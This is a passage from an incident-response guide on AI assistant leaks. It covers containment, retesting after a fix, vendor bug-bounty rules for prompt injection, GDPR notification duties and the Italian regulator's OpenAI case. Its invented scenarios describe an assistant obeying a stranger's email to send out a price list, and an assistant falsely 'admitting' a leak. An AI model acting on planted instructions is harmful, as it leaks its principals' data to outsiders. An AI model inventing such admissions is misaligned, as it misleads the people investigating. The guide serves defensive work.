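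If the cause is unclear, the safest response is to turn off both the search tool and the sending tool. Staff lose access to them for a few hours, but the team does not have to guess which failure it is facing.

Stopping a leak does not make the content secret again. When shared Claude conversations appeared in search results in July 2026, the search that revealed them had stopped working by the Monday. Clarke (2026) reports in *Claude AI users' chats found to be publicly available online* that people had already saved copies by then. Even after the page was removed, the owner of an exposed cryptocurrency key would have needed to move the money to a new wallet. A company likewise has to replace any leaked password, even if it deletes every copy it can find.

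Similarly, disconnecting an assistant from an account does not necessarily delete the data it has kept. Claire Vo revoked Instinct's access to her Google account, but the assistant later acted on email it had stored. The OECD's summary describes complaints about continued access to inboxes, but according to the AI Incident Database (2026), nobody confirmed continued access to Vo's Gmail. If the assistant still had access, Vo would need to find the connection that remained open, but if it was using stored copies, she would need the operator to delete them.

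### Counting, fixing and retesting

Once the leak has stopped, the team can look for the cause by rerunning the task with and without the suspect text. It also has to find out how many other people the same fault affected. It needs to count the people whose data leaked separately from the people who received it, because one salary file may describe 1,000 employees and reach a single reader.

In a hypothetical incident, a search fault lasts 12 days. The logs show 9,000 file searches, of which 240 returned something the employee was not allowed to read, and 31 of the resulting answers disclosed it. The team can confirm those 31 disclosures and should check whether the other 209 cases left protected content in logs or displayed reasoning. If the company had not kept the answers, it couldn't rule out disclosure in any of the 240 cases.

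After repairing the fault, the team repeats the original task under the original conditions. A few clean runs are weak evidence that the repair worked if the fault was rare. If 35% of runs disclosed salaries before the repair, a repair that changed nothing would pass 20 independent runs only about 0.02% of the time. If only 1% did, it would pass 82% of the time, and the team would need 299 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. For rare faults, testing the repaired component directly is more practical, for example by checking that the search never returns a forbidden file.

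After an injection, the retest should include reworded versions of the email that carried it, because a fix that blocks only the original wording would pass a test that uses nothing else. The team must also check that ordinary tasks still work before it turns the feature back on.

### What vendors rate and reward

If the fault is in a hosted product, the company has to report it to the vendor, and the vendor's rules affect how much attention the report gets. Microsoft's severity table for AI systems, as of November 2024, rates injection by its effect. An injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions for that user without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "important". An injection that only changes the output is a "content-related issue", which Microsoft assesses separately. Microsoft uses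 the table to triage reports, not to set payments.

Google's AI bug bounty programme has eight categories, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The most serious covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". SecurityWeek reports that these earn up to $20,000 in flagship products, compared with up to $15,000 for taking sensitive data. TechRadar lists prompt injection among the vulnerabilities covered, but anyone seeking either reward has to show what the injection did to a victim.

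OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It accepts reports of third-party injections that hijack a victim's agent and make it perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Reporters must supply detailed step-by-step instructions, according to heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security*. The programme excludes jailbreaks.

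| | Microsoft's severity table | Google's AI programme | OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection that only changes the output | Content-related issue, assessed separately | Does not meet the tests for the two rewards above | Not enough without harm or a leak |
| Injection that discloses a victim's data | Critical, or important if the victim must interact | Up to $15,000 | Eligible |
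| Revealed system prompt | Not in scope | Not a theft of user data by itself | Possible only as "other OpenAI proprietary information" |
| Revealed hidden reasoning | No category of its own | Not a theft of user data by itself | Eligible if it includes proprietary information |
| Reproducibility | No fixed rate, but ease of exploitation counts | Reporters should consult the programme's rules | At least 50% for third-party injection |

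Microsoft's exclusion of system prompts fits OWASP's advice to assume that hidden context can be discovered. OpenAI, however, rewards reports of leaked reasoning that contains proprietary information, probably because competitors could learn from it.

The 50% rule keeps reviewers from spending time on attacks that hardly ever work, but it excludes some dangerous ones. An attack that succeeds 20% of the time would not qualify, yet someone who sent it to ten people would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many runs a reporter needs. In ten runs, an attack with a true success rate of 50% would have about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, so a reporter should do more runs and state the total.

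Leaks that don't involve prompt injection mostly come under other rules. If a user can access data beyond their permissions, OpenAI sends the report to its separate Security Bug Bounty. OpenAI will sometimes pay for a fault that appears only in narrow conditions, as Uzonyi's reward shows. As of February 2025, the rules of Google's general programme covered flaws affecting the confidentiality of user data. Microsoft uses its ordinary definitions for leaks from causes such as badly configured storage.

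If someone uses the model itself to extract another user's input, Microsoft's AI table lists the flaw as "important" for confidential data and "low" for general or public data. These data classes come from Microsoft's severity table for online services. A reporter should therefore say what kind of data leaked but include no more of it than necessary.

### Duties under data protection law

A report can create a legal duty for the company even if the vendor rejects it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, that duty depends on the outcome, whether or not anyone attacked. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Priya's accidental view of three salaries can therefore be a breach.

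The definition of a personal data breach also covers some injections that disclose nothing. If a stranger's email makes the assistant overwrite employees' bank details, the alteration alone counts as a breach. The theft of a price list that contains no personal data does not, however costly, but the company may still have to tell a customer about the theft under a contract.

Articles 33 and 34 set different tests for telling regulators and individuals.

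| Risk to people's rights and freedoms | Tell the regulator? | Tell the individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | No | No |
| A risk, but not a high one | Yes, within 72 hours where feasible | Not required |
| High | Yes, within 72 hours where feasible | Yes, without undue delay, with limited exceptions |

The company must document every personal data breach, including those it doesn't report. The risk from a breach depends partly on how sensitive the data is, how many people it describes, and whether the recipient is likely to misuse it.

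These duties fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. A supplier that processes the data on the controller's behalf must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The company is the controller of its staff's salary data even if another firm runs the assistant.

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A team can therefore spend a short time checking whether a screenshot shows real data, but it can't delay the deadline by leaving the report unread. It can notify the regulator before finishing the investigation, because Article 33 allows it to send information in stages.

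Fabricated output discloses no real record, but it can still raise accuracy concerns if it makes false claims about a real person. When Italy's regulator began investigating OpenAI in 2023, one of its concerns was that some of ChatGPT's information about people was inaccurate.

### ChatGPT's 2023 incident in Italy

That investigation began after the cache fault of 20 March 2023, which showed some ChatGPT users other people's data. On 30 March, the regulator temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of data about people in Italy. It suspended the restriction on 11 April on condition that OpenAI make several changes.

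In its final decision, dated 2 November 2024, the Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The fine covered several alleged violations, including failing to notify the regulator of the March breach, training without an identified legal basis, and not checking users' ages.

*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, by the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, sets out both sides of that dispute. OpenAI said it had told the Irish regulator on 23 March 2023, within 72 hours of learning of the incident, and had assumed in good faith that the regulator would share the information. It also emailed everyone who might have been affected, including 440 people in Italy.

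The Italian regulator replied that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so no single regulator could act for all the others. OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, the day after it notified the Irish regulator. The Irish regulator did not formally recognise the subsidiary until February 2024.

The Italian regulator also treated OpenAI's emails to users as an admission of high risk, since Article 34 requires such messages only when the risk is high. OpenAI said the risk was not high and that it had written to users voluntarily. The regulator's inference is weak, because a company may have other good reasons to warn people. The regulator also did not need this inference for the charge under Article 33, which applies at a lower level of risk.

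On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the regulator lacked the authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. The court accepted that the Italian regulator had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024, but ruled that it should have passed the unfinished case to the Irish regulator once OpenAI had a recognised Irish establishment in February 2024.

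The Italian regulator had argued that cases over continuing violations should move, but that those over completed violations, such as a missed notification, should stay in Italy. The court rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case moves if the company gains an EU establishment before a final decision. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), other national regulators had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

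*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the judgment's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and says the judgment leaves a gap in enforcement for the period when a product launches. It also suggests that the question may be one for the EU's Court of Justice.

The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, so it did not decide whether OpenAI should have notified Italy. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the remaining questions. Just after the ruling, the Italian regulator had not decided whether to appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In November 2026, the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026)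 still ended with the annulment and listed no appeal.

The ruling therefore doesn't establish that notifying one regulator is enough. ADVANT Nctm warns that any national regulator may have jurisdiction over a company with no recognised EU establishment. Such a company should notify the regulator in each country where affected people live.

### Triage of three reports

The table applies these rules to three invented reports about the company assistant, assuming the company is based in the EU. The company chose the severity ratings itself, although the first follows Microsoft's reasoning about attacks that need no action from the victim.

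| Report | Severity | Owner | First action after saving the records | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While summarizing Priya's inbox, the assistant obeyed a Northgate email and sent Northgate the internal price list | Critical | Security team, with the assistant's developer | Turn off the sending tool, quarantine the email and check memory | No GDPR notice if the list contains no personal data. Check contracts |
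| Priya asked about staff costs and saw three colleagues' salaries | High | The team that runs file search | Turn off file search and check permissions | Record a personal data breach. Notify the regulator within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely |
| An employee sends a screenshot of a stranger's diagnosis, which the assistant "admits" came from another customer | High until the records settle it | Security team, then the model's provider | Search the company's records and ask the provider to search its own | None for an invented patient. Reassess if the record is real |

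The price list is not personal data, but the attack may have exposed more than the list. If the assistant also attached a spreadsheet with the names and phone numbers of other customers' buyers, the company also has to assess a personal data breach. In either case, the sales director needs to know quickly, because Northgate may already be using the prices in a negotiation.

The decision about the salaries depends partly on how many employees received them. If Priya was the only recipient and she deletes the screenshot and agrees to keep the figures private, the company might reasonably conclude that a risk is unlikely. That conclusion is much harder to defend if the logs contain 31 such answers to different employees. The company may want to tell the three colleagues even if the law doesn't require it. Given how the Italian regulator interpreted OpenAI's emails, the company should first write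 down its assessment of the risk and record that the message is voluntary.

If a search of the company's own files doesn't find the diagnosis, the report should stay open while the provider looks for the text in other customers' records and checks what the model received in that session. If it finds a real patient, it has to tell the customer responsible for that patient's data, who then decides about notification. If neither search finds a match and the logs show nothing unexpected in the context, the company can lower the severity and record a probable fabrication.
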